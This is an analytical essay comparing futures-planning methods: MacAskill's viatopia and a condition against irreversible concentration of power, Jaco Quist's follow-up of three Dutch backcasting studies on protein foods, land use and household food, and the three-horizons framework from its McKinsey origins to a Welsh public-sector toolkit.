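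The conditions also do not specify a target year or an order of steps, so planners have to add these. Whistler did so through task forces that reviewed progress every year and set priorities for the next, according to CRC Research's *Community Engagement in Whistler2020*.

### Viatopia: conditions for a future with AI

The case for planning from conditions rather than from a picture of the future is strongest when nobody can draw a convincing picture. William MacAskill, a moral philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he has "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings looks like. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he proposes aiming for viatopia, "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". People can aim for this state without agreeing on the final destination, much as a teenager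 can get a good education before choosing a career.

MacAskill contrasts this with two other attitudes. Utopianism means designing an ideal society and aiming for it. He thinks any such design would probably appal our descendants, as many past utopias appal us. Protopianism means solving the most urgent problems one at a time. He sees more merit in it, but doubts that it can set priorities when superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain) brings many huge problems at once. For example, it may not settle whether people should speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security.

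His provisional list of what viatopia might include has two parts. The first covers things that would help a society whatever its aims, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and very low catastrophic risk. The second covers measures that help a society choose its direction, including keeping many futures possible, encouraging people to reflect on their values, and letting better arguments win over time.

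This is an end state in the backcasting sense, even though MacAskill does not want society to stop there. It differs from the pictured AI futures that RAND used in a 2024 workshop, and in some ways from The Natural Step's conditions. Most of his items are goods to have more of, not harms to exclude, and he gives no minimums or weights for them. Pursuing abundance is a reason to speed up AI, while keeping catastrophic risk low may be a reason to slow it down. Without weights, the list is not yet enough to answer the question he uses against protopianism.

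MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord had earlier proposed the long reflection, a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what a good future would be. MacAskill now treats it as one possible form of viatopia. It is more specific than viatopia because it rules out irreversible choices about humanity's future during the debate. But someone has to enforce the delay, and that body could become very powerful.

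### Testing a condition on power

A planner might try to turn part of viatopia into a condition like The Natural Step's, such as "no irreversible concentration of power". Here, power is concentrated when a small group can make decisions that everyone else must accept, and the concentration is irreversible when nobody outside the group has a realistic way to undo it.

The condition is plausibly necessary. Viatopia requires a society that can correct its course, and a society under permanent rulers can correct only the mistakes those rulers admit. Permanent rulers could turn out to be wise and kind, but the society would then have reached a good future by luck. This possibility is a stronger objection to the condition if the goal is a good outcome by any route than if the goal is to be on track for one.

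Sharing power widely is clearly not sufficient, because a world that does so could still suffer a terrible war or an engineered pandemic. In its introduction to a series of essays on improving the future, Forethought (2025) argues that on most plausible views only a narrow range of futures is mostly great. If so, even a long list of safeguards could leave people with a future far worse than the best available.

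The condition is fairly general. Johnston and colleagues turn each of their conditions into a rule that a single organisation should eliminate its contribution to the problem. An AI company, an army or a parliament could apply the same rule to power. The condition is less distinct, since it overlaps with MacAskill's aim of keeping many futures possible and with The Natural Step's principle of influence.

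Concreteness is the weakest point. A few cases show how far the wording goes:

| Proposal | What the condition implies |
|---|---|
| A company secretly trains military AI to obey its chief executive, so that he can seize control for good | Ruled out |
| A president replaces the police with obedient AI systems and abolishes elections | Ruled out if nobody could reverse it |
| Three companies own nearly all advanced AI, under courts able to break them up | Allowed for as long as the courts can really do it |
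| A permanent world body can shut down any data centre | Depends on who can remove its leaders |
| Governments delay superintelligence by ten years | Undecided |
| AI systems receive legal rights | Undecided |

"Irreversible" is hard to apply, because people may not know whether a concentration of power can be undone until they try to undo it. The Natural Step partly avoids this problem because its principles concern trends. Planners could likewise require that people's ability to remove those who hold power over them does not keep declining. They could then track court rulings, elections and the independence of the police from year to year, although this would give little warning of a sudden coup.

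MacAskill's own list contains a related conflict. He wants viatopia's structures to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them, which looks like entrenched power to anyone who thinks the structures are wrong. A constitution that protects elections is easier to defend than one that protects a ruling council, but the condition on power would need more detail to distinguish between the two.

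The questions from step D help with some of this. A government might, for example, propose merging all advanced AI development into one national project for five years to stop companies racing each other. The merger would move away from the condition for now, because it puts more power in fewer hands. Its supporters could defend it as a platform, like R134a, that makes a safer arrangement possible later. Electrolux could stop using R134a because it controlled its own production lines and had a commercial reason to change. The heads of the national project would have strong reasons to keep it going, and by the fifth year they might have the most capable AI in the country. The five-year limit would constrain them only if a court or legislature could still enforce it, and like an AI company's promise to pause, it could be rewritten before it took effect.

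## Dutch food and land-use studies: what had changed ten years later

The accounts of Electrolux and Whistler come mostly from people who develop or teach The Natural Step's method, and both focus on a decision that went well. In his doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Backcasting for a sustainable future* (2007), Jaco Quist applied a harder test by returning to three Dutch participatory backcasts, one of which he had run himself, to find out what they had led to.

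Two of the three studies had led to a good deal of further research, product development or local experiment, but all of it was still in niches. The third had led to almost nothing. Quist, Thissen and Vergragt (2011) discuss these outcomes in *The impact and spin-off of participatory backcasting: From vision to niche*.

The phrase "the impact after 10 years" in Quist's thesis slightly overstates the interval. He did most of his interviews in 2004 and 2005, about eight years after the protein and land-use studies ended and five years after the household study. The studies' target years were still 15 to 45 years away, so he asked whether anyone was moving towards the futures they described, rather than whether those futures had come true.

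### A twentieth of the damage

The protein and land-use studies belonged to the Sustainable Technology Development programme, which the Dutch government ran from 1993 to 2001 with the support of five ministries. Its planners started with a calculation. Suppose that in fifty years the world has twice as many people and that each is, on average, five times as rich. If nothing else changes, they will do ten times as much damage to the environment as people do today. To bring the total down to half of today's level, they would have to do only a twentieth of the damage for each unit of wealth:

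2 × 5 × 2 = 20

This "factor 20" was part of every end state in the programme. It was less exact than it looks, since the ministries' own assumptions supported any factor from 10 to 30. Senior people at the ministries and some leading companies approved it before the individual studies began, so the participants in those studies had no say in it.

Quist compared four versions of backcasting, including Robinson's and The Natural Step's, and condensed them into five steps:

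1. Analyse the problem, and agree on goals and assumptions.
2. Describe a future that meets the goals.
3. Look back from that future and work out what would have to change.
4. Fill in the details, test them, and draw up an agenda of things to do next.
5. Persuade organisations to take up the agenda, and help them start.

Robinson's procedure ended with an analysis of the scenario's effects. Quist's last step exists because even an excellent study can go unused.

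Practitioners now often carry out the third step as a what-how-who analysis, asking what would have to change, how, and who would have to do it. One future in the household study, for example, was a home with an automated kitchen that orders its own food. The team's list of necessary changes included new appliances, biodegradable packaging, supermarkets that deliver, and people who take sustainability "for granted". No one can bring about that last change by a decision on a given date. The team's list of who mattered covered nearly everyone, including consumers, shops, food companies, makers of packaging and kitchens, and the government. Most of this was still too vague to count as a decision point.

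Many studies also answer only some of the questions. In *Combining backcasting and transition management in the community arena*, Quist, Wittmayer and colleagues distinguish backcasts that focus on how change could happen from those that focus on who could bring it about.

Quist found that the backward step was the least developed part of the method, "underdeveloped in methodological terms". Both Dutch versions included it as a separate step, but neither came with a technique for doing it. In the protein study, the researchers reached it only after they had analysed most of the options, and Quist could not tell afterwards which of their proposed steps came from working backward and which from forward planning. This makes it difficult to credit the results to backward reasoning rather than to two years of well-funded work on an interesting problem.

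### Replacing 40% of Dutch meat

The protein study began with a 1992 proposal to grow meat from animal tissue. The programme dropped that idea after a feasibility study in 1993, because the technology was too immature and seemed unlikely to reach factor 20. It turned to foods made from plants, moulds and single-celled organisms, which it called novel protein foods.

The main project ran from 1994 to 1996. Three ministries, Unilever's research arm and the biotechnology company Gist-brocades funded it, and the starch producer Avebe helped fund the last part. Nine research groups took part. Companies, officials, consumer organisations and environmental groups met three times to discuss the results. Some of them wanted to consider other answers, such as eating less meat, but the project's objectives were fixed and excluded these.

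By 2005, novel protein foods would replace 5% of the meat that the Dutch ate, and by 2035 they would replace nearly 40%. In the end state, they would do a twentieth of the environmental damage of meat.

The 40% target appears to have come from a forecast. The experts expected processed products, such as sausages and minced meat, to grow from 45% to 75% of the market over forty years as people bought fewer plain cuts. They thought good substitutes could replace half of the processed products but none of the plain cuts. Half of 75% is 37.5%, which is close to 40%. The study therefore depended on the kind of trend extrapolation that backcasting is supposed to avoid. If the Dutch had kept buying plain cuts, the target would have been too high even with perfect substitutes. Many participants never accepted the 40%, although they thought 5% would be easy.

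The researchers analysed seven foods in detail and estimated that each would do 10 to 30 times less environmental damage than pork. They also drew up an agenda with seven groups of activities. Most were uncontroversial, such as consumer research and product development, but the last included measures to help the new industry grow and the meat industry shrink.

The largest result was a research programme called Profetas, which ran from 1999 to 2004 with 15 projects and nearly 50 people. It cost about 3 million guilders, or €1.4 million. The board of the national research council gave 1.1 million guilders, and two other public research funders together gave about the same. The Ministry of Agriculture added 400,000. Five companies and a food research centre together gave 300,000, so companies paid for at most a tenth of the programme. Three of the five companies left before the end, after takeovers,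 sales or changes of strategy.

In business, Gist-brocades had become part of the chemicals group DSM, which developed a food ingredient from mould protein with another company, Boekos, and a research institute. DSM postponed its launch in late 2004 because a supermarket price war had made meat very cheap. The dairy company Campina did launch a meat substitute, Valess, in 2005. It spent €3 million on marketing it, the largest sum in Quist's account and more than twice the whole budget of Profetas. But an independent cook had invented Valess and sold Campina the patent. Campina had attended one of the study's meetings, but Quist found no confirmation that this was linked to Valess, so the spending is among the hardest to connect to the backcast.

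The Ministry of the Environment thought the study's results were too academic to base policy on, but it was interested in the subject. It commissioned its own study of how to increase demand for meat substitutes and supported events to promote them. Vegetarian groups were enthusiastic, and an organisation that advises consumers on the environment began to include meat substitutes in its advice. Many environmentalists were less enthusiastic because they preferred organic meat, disliked industrial food, and worried that the new products would contain genetically modified crops.

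### The Agriculture Ministry steps back

By 2004 the Ministry of Agriculture had decided that it had done enough for novel protein foods and that the market could do the rest. In October 2006 the minister gave parliament the ministry's official view of Profetas and said that the government could not dictate a change in the protein people eat.

There was a case for this. Sales of meat substitutes were growing by 10% to 15% a year, and the ministry argued that companies now had enough basic knowledge to develop products at their own expense. But Quist also reports that the ministry was increasingly aware that these foods might compete with meat, which was very important to the Dutch economy. The market was also not doing especially well at the time, as DSM's postponed launch shows.

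The ministry was still strongly interested in new proteins as animal feed. After the outbreak of mad cow disease, farmers could no longer feed animal protein to their livestock, and they had become dependent on soy. One research project at Wageningen University also moved from protein for people towards protein for farmed fish and veal calves. Feeding a meat substitute to calves is a very clear case of capture, though it may well have reduced veal's environmental damage.

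The backcast had exposed the underlying conflict, since its agenda required the meat industry to shrink, but it left open who would make that happen. The obvious candidate, since the Ministry of the Environment handed over responsibility for food consumption in 2001, had been the Ministry of Agriculture, which also looked after the interests of livestock farmers. In terms of the gas-boiler town example, the ministry was a planner with good reasons not to follow the pathway.

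Meat substitutes also missed the first milestone, with a share still below 5% when Quist finished his thesis. In the mid-2020s the Dutch were still eating many times more meat than substitutes, although earlier growth had looked promising. A share of 5% in 2005, growing by 10% to 15% a year in a market of constant size, would have reached 40% between 2020 and 2027, well before the target date of 2035. To meet the target now, the Dutch would have to change their diets much faster in the next nine years than they did in the previous thirty.

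A check after ten years cannot easily show whether a small market growing by 12% a year will eventually transform an industry or level off at a few per cent of it.

### Several uses for the same field

The land-use study dealt with competition for the Dutch countryside among farms, nature reserves, water companies and holidaymakers. The usual answer was to give each its own area, but the study's participants wanted to combine these uses, so that a single farm might produce milk, protect drinking water and maintain a habitat, and be paid for all three. The end state was a region of such farms, with scenarios for 2020.

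The programme chose Winterswijk, an area of small fields and woods in the eastern Netherlands where intensive livestock farming had polluted the soil and water. The Ministry of Agriculture resisted at first but eventually approved the project. The researchers interviewed farmers' organisations, regional authorities, nature groups, and energy and water companies about their goals for the area, then mapped all the goals. Over much of the region, the same land could serve five to ten purposes, and the goals could be combined in several ways.

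This result showed that the conflict was not mainly about a lack of space. When the researchers worked backward from the regional vision, they found that it required organisations and institutions, as well as technology, that were missing. For example, a meadow may be suitable for both cattle and water storage, but the farmer still needs to know who will pay for storing the water.

The team designed seven types of farm, each with at least three functions, and chose three to work out in detail. One centred on nature, one on a country estate and one on meat. In November 1996 a steering group of 20 regional representatives formed, and within a few months it took responsibility for the whole project. The provincial government, an energy company, the water company, several nature organisations and the local branch of a bank had said they were willing to contribute money.

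On 1 December 1997 the province of Gelderland took over the work as a demonstration programme, and many regional organisations took part in its projects. There were public meetings in the area at the end of that year. People who had worked on the study also turned its approach into a method for rural planning and used it in other Dutch regions. As with protein foods, the follow-up was substantial but limited to a niche, and it fell far short of changing how the country used its farmland.

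The handover to Gelderland is the best example in the three studies of a planner taking charge. Before the original project closed down, a public body with some authority over the area agreed to run a programme. But Winterswijk had advantages, which were part of why the programme had picked it. Local people were enthusiastic, and farmers, nature groups and others already worked together in a local body.

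### Three futures for the kitchen

The household study, which Quist ran himself from 1998 to 2000, was part of a project in five countries that received about €2 million from the European Union. The Dutch work on food cost about €100,000. After 31 interviews, some 18 people from companies, government, research and public interest groups met for a day to answer the question of how people could eat sustainably in 2050. They produced ideas for three end states:

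- **Intelligent Cooking and Storing:** an automated kitchen orders food, reuses heat and water, and heats ready-made meals with microchips that pass cooking instructions to the microwave.
- **Super-Rant:** a neighbourhood centre combines a supermarket with a restaurant, and many homes keep little more than a microwave and a small fridge.
- **Local and Green:** people grow much of their own food and buy the rest from nearby farms.

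The researchers then tested the three futures, which was probably the most valuable part of the study. When they used energy figures from existing restaurants, Super-Rant came out worse than the way people already ate, although replacing hundreds of small kitchens with one large one sounds efficient. Consumers in three small discussion groups liked Local and Green best of the three, but a large majority preferred their present lives to any of them.

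A second workshop, with 22 people, worked on ways to make the futures happen. Some participants saw opportunities and applied for grants together. Boekos, then the leading Dutch producer of vegetarian protein foods, and a research institute sought funding to develop kitchen appliances for novel proteins, but the funder rejected their bid. Boekos also led an unsuccessful bid for €450,000 to match sustainable food production with sustainable kitchens. In 2001 Quist's own research group and its partners applied for another €450,000 to make restaurants and catering more sustainable. They were shortlisted and received a little money to improve the proposal, but didn't win the grant.

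After that the partners moved on to other work, and attention to the three futures faded. The Ministry of the Environment told Quist that it had drawn inspiration from the study but had not used the results in its policy analysis. Public interest groups started no new activities, although one used the study's environmental data. Siemens later sold a front door that could accept food deliveries while nobody was home, much like the one in Intelligent Cooking and Storing, but the product had no connection with the study. The method remained in use in university courses and a few later research projects.

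### What helped and what got in the way

The three studies differed in several ways that could explain their results.

| | Protein foods | Land use | Household food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support from senior officials | Yes | Yes, through the same programme | No |
| Money from partners | Three ministries and three companies | Offers from several regional bodies | None beyond the EU grant |
| Leadership afterwards | Two well-connected promoters | Province of Gelderland | Nobody |
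| Visions | One | One, for a single region | Three |
| Purpose | To start follow-up | To start follow-up | Mainly to develop and test a method |

Quist thinks follow-up usually began with one person. Someone at a company or university saw an opportunity in the vision, had enough standing to get the employer's support, found partners, and sought funding. The protein study had two such people. Its manager, Hans Linsen, knew the food industry, and the chairman of the whole programme, Leo Jansen, knew the research funders. The household study had no one like this. Quist felt he couldn't promote any of the three futures because he was supposed to be managing the discussion between their supporters.

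Having three futures helped people learn, since they could compare them and see that eating at a neighbourhood centre might use more energy than cooking at home. But it also divided a small group of participants among three causes. The EU would not fund a research project to put its results into practice, so the last of Quist's five steps was never officially part of the work.

The protein vision survived partly because people changed it. Profetas dropped the 40% target, narrowed its research to green peas and considered the world's protein supply rather than only the Dutch one. The Ministry of the Environment promoted vegetarian products already in the shops instead of focusing on the distant future. Quist suggests that such changes may be necessary for a vision to spread. He may be right, but allowing them makes it easier to claim that a vision succeeded. Everyone kept the belief that sustainable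 meat-free protein foods would become important in people's diets, which vegetarians had believed in some form long before the study.

Much of what went wrong had little to do with the quality of the studies. In 2001 a meat company bought Boekos, the most active company in both food studies, and ended all of Boekos's work on vegetarian foods. The kitchen maker Atag, a keen participant in the household study, lost a lot of money and was sold to a competitor. European rules on novel foods made DSM's ingredient slower and more expensive to develop. Planners could follow all five steps without considering what would happen if their main industrial partner were sold.

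### How much three cases can prove

Three cases are too few to show which of these factors mattered. The household study lacked official support, money from partners and a leader, so any one of these gaps, or all of them together, could have been decisive. It was also the only one of the three outside the government programme. Quist wanted to include both successes and failures, which helps in looking for explanations, but it means the two successes out of three can't be used to estimate how often backcasts succeed.

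There was also no comparison group, as nobody followed a similar food or farming problem on which the government had spent the same money without a backcast. Sales of meat substitutes might have grown anyway, since brands such as Quorn and Tivall were already doing well, and the smaller Dutch producers gave similar accounts of getting on with their own business.

The clearest evidence of an effect concerns Profetas. In 1995 the board of the national research council had already decided to fund a multidisciplinary programme on an environmental issue. Jansen was in the small group of scientists who discussed possible topics, and the group suggested building on his programme's results, including the protein study. The backcast doesn't seem to have increased research funding, but it very probably helped determine what a good part of it was for. Few evaluations of backcasting can identify a decision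 like this one, which people would otherwise have made differently. However, decisions about research are much easier to influence than decisions about what farmers may do or what meat costs.

Quist, his supervisor Philip Vergragt and John Robinson, who sat on his doctoral committee, all had reasons to hope that backcasting worked. Quist had joined the protein study in 1994 and run the household study. Vergragt, one of his two supervisors, had helped to write the proposal for the government programme. Many of the people Quist interviewed had also taken part in the studies, and they may have remembered their own influence as larger than it was. To his credit, Quist judged his own project most harshly, writing that it could not be seen as "a great success", and he recorded the missing link with Valess when he could have left it out.

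Failed grant applications could provide a better test. The bid on restaurants narrowly missed funding, and a researcher could follow a few dozen bids like it, some from backcasts and some not, to see which ideas survived rejection. If visions guide people, those from backcasts should last longer without money. The household visions did not last, but they are only one example.

### Larger reviews

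Reviews of more cases have not filled the gap. In 2011 the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency (PBL) helped organise a workshop in Budapest that examined 15 backcasts and asked what made them effective. PBL's *Building Bridges from the Present to Desired Futures* concludes that both participation and numbers were essential in every one. Quist's cases suggest that these are not enough, since nothing came of the household study even though it had workshops and an environmental assessment.

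In *Advancing participatory backcasting for climate change adaptation planning* (2023), van der Voorn, Quist and colleagues compared the settings, methods, results and impact of ten studies from Africa, Europe and North America on how communities could prepare for a changing climate. Their recommendations include better computer models, measures that hold up in several different futures, and ways to switch between pathways when conditions change. They also want marginal groups to take a larger part, and planners to do more to get results used in real decisions. Quist had made a similar point about using results in 2007, when he argued for making follow-up a separate step, which suggests that backcasters had still not solved the problem sixteen years later.

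Local sustainability plans had a similar history. After the 1992 Rio Earth Summit, many towns around the world drew up plans with their residents under the name Local Agenda 21. Quist and colleagues report that these planning processes involved unprecedented numbers of citizens but did not get beyond flagship projects. One explanation they give is that the processes had no formal decision-making power.

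The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009) is the widest review, covering 52 publications on scenario planning in general. Only one of them measured the effect on an organisation's performance. It found that British water companies and IT consultancies that used scenarios had higher profits and better returns on capital. This is weak evidence that scenarios help, since a well-run company may be more likely both to make money and to hold planning exercises. It is even weaker evidence for backcasting, which usually has public goals that profits don't measure.

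The review found better evidence that people learn from scenarios than that scenarios influence policy. At workshops in California, for example, the managers of a water agency came to understand the risks of climate change better and changed their views on how to respond. The review gives a reason for the weaker evidence on policy, which is that a company commissioning scenarios is a single client with a fairly clear aim, whereas a government has many departments that want different things. This fits the Dutch protein study, whose sponsors included two ministries that wanted different things from it. The ministry responsible for meat ended up in charge of the subject.

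## Three horizons: from corporate growth planning to public policy in Wales

By 2006 the Dutch Ministry of Agriculture was looking after livestock farmers while also setting policy on foods that might replace their meat. Three horizons is a way to expose such conflicts before anyone writes a plan. But it began as advice to companies on how to keep growing, and people still use the name for both versions.

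### A company and its next businesses

The corporate version comes from *The Alchemy of Growth* (1999), in which the McKinsey consultants Baghai, Coley and White advised managers to defend and extend their core businesses, build new ones, and seed options for later, all at the same time. According to the book-summary service getAbstract, the reasoning is that every business eventually declines, so a company can outlive its core businesses only by continually adding new ones.

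For a company that makes gas boilers, for example, the first horizon is the boiler business, which earns most of its profit. The second is a heat-pump factory that requires heavy spending now but could become very profitable. The third includes a small investment, a 10% stake in a start-up that stores heat in salt. If all goes well, heat pumps become the core business and the company carries on under the same name.

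McKinsey Quarterly's *Enduring Ideas* explains the diagram, which plots growth in value against time. The time axis shows ventures moving from the third horizon to the second and then the first. It does not show when managers should attend to each horizon, because they have to manage all three at once.

Many organisations attached dates to the horizons anyway. *The Fatal Flaw of the Three Horizons Model* (Blank, 2019) gives an example in which the first horizon covers products due in 3 to 12 months, the second 24 to 36 months, and the third, for disruptive ideas, 36 to 72 months. Steve Blank, an entrepreneur known for his work on start-up methods, objected that disruption no longer takes that long, because newcomers can use existing technology. Uber needed only smartphones, drivers and a new business model. A taxi company that expected disruption in five years could have lost its customers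 by then.

Blank (2015) had already suggested a way round the problem in *Lean Innovation Management*. He sorted the horizons by whether a company knows its business model, partly knows it, or is still searching for it. By this definition, a third-horizon product could go on sale next month.

Mehrdad Baghai replied in the comments under the 2019 article that the timing had never been fixed, and that the third horizon was 10 to 20 years away for some forestry companies but 18 months away for chip makers. He added that he and his co-authors had designed the framework to manage growth, not innovation, so what mattered was when a business would bring in earnings. Blank accepted these points and said he had wanted to warn against the dates people had come to associate with each horizon.

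Blank and Baghai were timing different things. Another reader pointed out that Uber had first pitched to investors in 2008 and had still never made money. Uber was a slow third-horizon bet for its investors, even though it reached taxi companies very quickly. Baghai's reply deals with the dates, but Blank was right to worry that a framework built around a company's own future earnings gives it little warning of how another company's product may affect those earnings.

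### From a company to a society

The other version grew out of Intelligent Infrastructure Systems, a British government study of transport over the next fifty years. According to Future Stewards, the group that now looks after the framework, Tony Hodgson developed the framework's systems side, then used it in the study with Andrew Curry and Bill Sharpe. The government published the results in 2006. Sharpe and colleagues note that Britain was spending about £8 billion a year on transport infrastructure, some of which would last for a century.

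Hodgson and Sharpe based the new version on "structural insight rather than calendar time" in *Deepening Futures with System Structure* (2007). Curry and Hodgson developed it in a 2008 paper, and Sharpe did so in a 2013 book. It differs from McKinsey's version in its subject and in other ways.

| | Corporate version | Societal version |
|---|---|---|
| The horizons | One company's current, emerging and possible businesses | Competing ways of doing something, such as getting to work |
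| Fate of the first | Managers get the most out of it, and the company survives | It fits changing conditions less and less, and declines |
| Who chooses the third | The company's leaders | Nobody in particular, as several visions compete |
| Meaning of success | Growth in value | Open to dispute |

A company's leaders can move money from boilers to heat pumps, and the shareholders who lose on one gain on the other. In a national transport system, no one has the authority to move all the money, and the winners and losers are usually different people who may disagree about what an improvement would be. The societal version of three horizons therefore has to deal with values as well as investments. Hodgson and Sharpe's example is the organic food movement, whose supporters wanted to change how people judge food and kept working towards that whether or not the market was ready.

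They also compare social change to turning an overgrown garden into a meadow. After a gardener clears the brambles and sows wild flowers, the weeds may do best in the first year because they get more light. The gardener has to protect small patches of flowers for several years before the meadow can survive without help. Similarly, an established system can benefit from changes meant to begin replacing it.

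The transport study did expose a missing step of this kind. Participants concluded that more efficient vehicles would not be enough, because people would travel more and cancel out much of the gain. A sustainable system would also have to limit demand, for example by designing cities so that people needed to travel less. Someone working only on improving cars might have missed this.

Calendar dates have also returned to the societal version. *Mapping archetype scenarios across the three horizons* (2024) describes the first horizon as a future of continuity that people often take to be the next three to five years. Blank's objection then applies again, since a group that puts the third horizon decades away may overlook something already under way.

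### A session, step by step

Sharpe and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a Scottish local authority that was preparing for the Curriculum for Excellence, a national reform of what schools teach and how. The authority had to keep its schools running while it made the change.

Participants start with the first horizon and discuss how the present system is failing. In Scotland, new technology could adapt lessons to each pupil, which put the roles of teacher, classroom and school in question. Participants then skip to the third horizon and describe what they would like instead. The Scottish group wanted children to take more responsibility for their learning, and teachers to be learners too.

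Next they look for places where some of this already happens, which practitioners call "pockets of the future in the present". The Scottish group considered local schools and education systems in other countries. This step helps check the vision, because an idea that no school has managed to carry out probably deserves more doubt than one that already works at a nearby school.

Participants turn to the second horizon only after this, listing the innovations already under way. In Scotland these included free online courses from outside the school system. The group can argue over whether each innovation would help to replace the present system or end up sustaining it.

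The last step is to decide what to keep. Sharpe and colleagues find that discussions easily become a contest between a bad present and a good future, although people will still need parts of any real system. An inquiry for the Carnegie UK Trust into the future of rural areas had this difficulty with land ownership. Participants saw the old pattern of large estates as a barrier to new uses of land, but the estates also made some of those uses possible, since their owners were starting to produce wind and water power and collecting generous subsidies for it.

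It makes sense to discuss the third horizon before the second, because people who went straight from today's problems to today's innovations would tend to judge each innovation by how well it fixes the present system. Capita's *Using the Three Horizons Method* (2026), a guide for facilitators, uses the same order.

A session resembles a backcast in this respect, but participants don't have to work out what must be true by which year. They can write "stop selling gas boilers" in the middle of the map without deciding who should stop or when, so a session may produce no decision points.

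The facilitators also supplied some of the items on the Scottish map to get people thinking. This probably helped, as the participants had limited time, but it makes it harder to tell whose view of the future the map represents.

### Manager, entrepreneur and visionary

Each horizon also stands for an attitude that people bring to a meeting. The manager keeps the present system going, the entrepreneur looks for chances to introduce something new, and the visionary works towards a different future. The same person can hold all three attitudes at different times.

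Sharpe and colleagues list what managers, entrepreneurs and visionaries think of one another, in words from real sessions. Managers dismiss the visionary's ideas as "fanciful and irrelevant". Entrepreneurs see managers as slow-moving dinosaurs, while visionaries complain that entrepreneurs are misusing their vision. Each can also see the others more generously. The visionary will need the manager's money and skills, for example, and the manager will need something to move to when the present system stops working.

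Louisa Petchey of Public Health Wales, the country's public health agency, wrote a toolkit for Welsh public bodies that turns this into a short play. Participants perform two versions of the play, which is set in an imaginary city called Citiesville.

In the first version, the manager in charge of transport has about five minutes to spare. People make 85% of journeys in Wales by car, so the manager intends to spend the whole budget on fixing potholes and reducing traffic jams. The entrepreneur recommends electric and hydrogen cars. The visionary objects that these will also cause traffic jams, and wants public transport, walking and cycling instead. They insult each other, and the manager ends the meeting.

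In the second version they listen. The visionary explains that about a quarter of Welsh families have no car, and that some young people can't get to job interviews because they can't afford the bus. The manager hadn't thought about that, and agrees to encourage lift-sharing and working from home while building up facilities for cycling, buses and electric vehicles.

This is a much better meeting, but it does not resolve the disagreement about money. The manager begins by saying there isn't enough money for an overhaul, but a few lines later agrees to invest in three kinds of transport at once. Nobody has to cancel a road or tell drivers they will pay more. The script usefully teaches people to be curious about one another's views, but it makes the conflict look like a misunderstanding.

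Three horizons can help when a conflict comes from a misunderstanding. In the Carnegie inquiry, commissioners who had seemed stuck in one horizon turned out to have useful ideas about the other horizons, and Sharpe and colleagues report that many earlier disagreements disappeared. The method would probably have helped less with the Dutch Ministry of Agriculture, because the ministry already understood that meat substitutes might compete with meat.

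### The Welsh toolkit and its users

Wales had an unusual reason to want a method like this. Its Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires public bodies to balance short-term needs against the ability to meet long-term ones. Officials used to annual budgets now had to consider people who weren't born yet, and the Act did not provide a technique for doing so. The office of the country's Future Generations Commissioner worked with Public Health Wales on the toolkit.

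Public Health Wales' *Future-proof your planning with easy-to-use tool* describes a Three Horizons toolkit intended to help public bodies avoid decisions that don't stand the test of time. The toolkit was available by April 2020, when the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development recommended it as "usefully accessible" in *Three Horizons Toolkit for Welsh Government and public bodies*.

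The three-horizons method is accessible. Petchey's shortest workshop takes 30 minutes, with five minutes for each of four questions and ten for groups to report back. In her example, which is about skills, participants name three trends that will force change, describe the skills they would like Wales to have in 2050, find one or two places in the world where this is already happening, and list three Welsh projects intended to improve things. The question of what to keep from the present system is optional, so a group short of time will probably skip it.

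Petchey warns that filling in the map is "a very subjective exercise", and her own examples show this. Her transport map classes electric cars as helping to sustain the present system and hydrogen cars as helping to replace it, but the visionary in her script objects to both because they are still cars. Drivers have since bought far more electric cars than hydrogen ones. Another map, on jobs, includes "Tech & AI harnessed" in the third horizon without specifying who would harness them.

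She finds past innovations easier to sort. The MiniDisc of 1992 left the music business much as it was, while the iPod of 2001 opened the way to fully digital music and then to streaming. This is clear now, but an executive choosing between the two technologies in the 1990s would have needed to know it in advance.

The toolkit is intended for anyone in a public body whose decisions affect future generations. It doesn't name any council or health board that had used it, and it reports no results and no decision that came out of a session.

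The later resource *Beyond the present* (Malcheva, Petchey and Elias, 2024) recommends three horizons both for making a plan and for carrying it out. It presents 14 Welsh case studies of long-term thinking, on subjects such as housing, water monitoring, healthy weight and a 100-year strategy for the Welsh Centre for International Affairs. Three horizons is only one of the resource's eleven methods, so the case studies are not 14 trials of it. The people who did the work supplied the examples. The foreword, by a deputy commissioner and a director of Public Health Wales, invites readers to write in with what they achieve.

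This evidence is testimony, and most people who write in will have an achievement to report. A Welsh council that starts planning further ahead may also be doing so because the law now requires it.

The method's spread is weak evidence too. Future Stewards reports that the University of York teaches it to 150 to 175 undergraduates at a time, who use it to plan how to transform parts of the city. This shows that people can learn it quickly and that lecturers find it worth teaching.

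A better test would be fairly cheap. Local public bodies in Wales have to draw up joint well-being plans. Some groups could hold a three-horizons session before they start writing, and others could hold an ordinary meeting of the same length. Three years later, a researcher could compare what the groups had funded. Failing that, the toolkit is now more than six years old, so someone could ask the people who used it what came of it, as Jaco Quist did with the Dutch backcasts.

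### What the curves leave out

The usual diagram has three curves. The first horizon starts high and falls, the third starts low and rises, and the second forms a hump between them. The curves are not based on measurements, although they look like a graph of data. McKinsey put growth in value on the vertical axis. Hodgson and Sharpe changed this to "strategic fit", Sharpe and colleagues to "prevalence", and Petchey to "dominance". These quantities can move in different directions, since a system may stay dominant for decades after it has stopped fitting its conditions.

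The choice of unit can also affect when the curves cross. Suppose the town that wants to give up gas has 10,000 homes, all with gas boilers that last 15 years, so about 667 need replacing each year. If 60% of those households now choose heat pumps, heat pumps already lead in annual sales. But only 400 homes switch each year, so it will take twelve and a half years for half the town to have one. A heat-pump salesman counting sales and a gas supplier counting homes could therefore both draw accurate maps that put the crossing more than twelve years apart.

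The curves also leave out causes. Whoever draws the diagram decides that the third horizon rises, and nothing in it shows what would make the curve rise faster or stop. In the same chapter, Hodgson and Sharpe separately draw causal loops to show how changes reinforce or restrain one another. In one of their transport scenarios, dependable services encourage people to travel more, until the stress of a relentless system limits travel. Sharpe and colleagues likewise suggest adding systems maps to study feedback and scenarios to explore uncertainty, but a half-hour workshop has no time for either.

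The curves do not give probabilities either. Petchey acknowledges that the model assumes the present way of working cannot last. That may be a fair assumption about petrol cars, but participants who start from it are unlikely to discover that the first horizon is still viable. The diagram also allows only one successful third horizon, although participants may have proposed several and all of them could fail.

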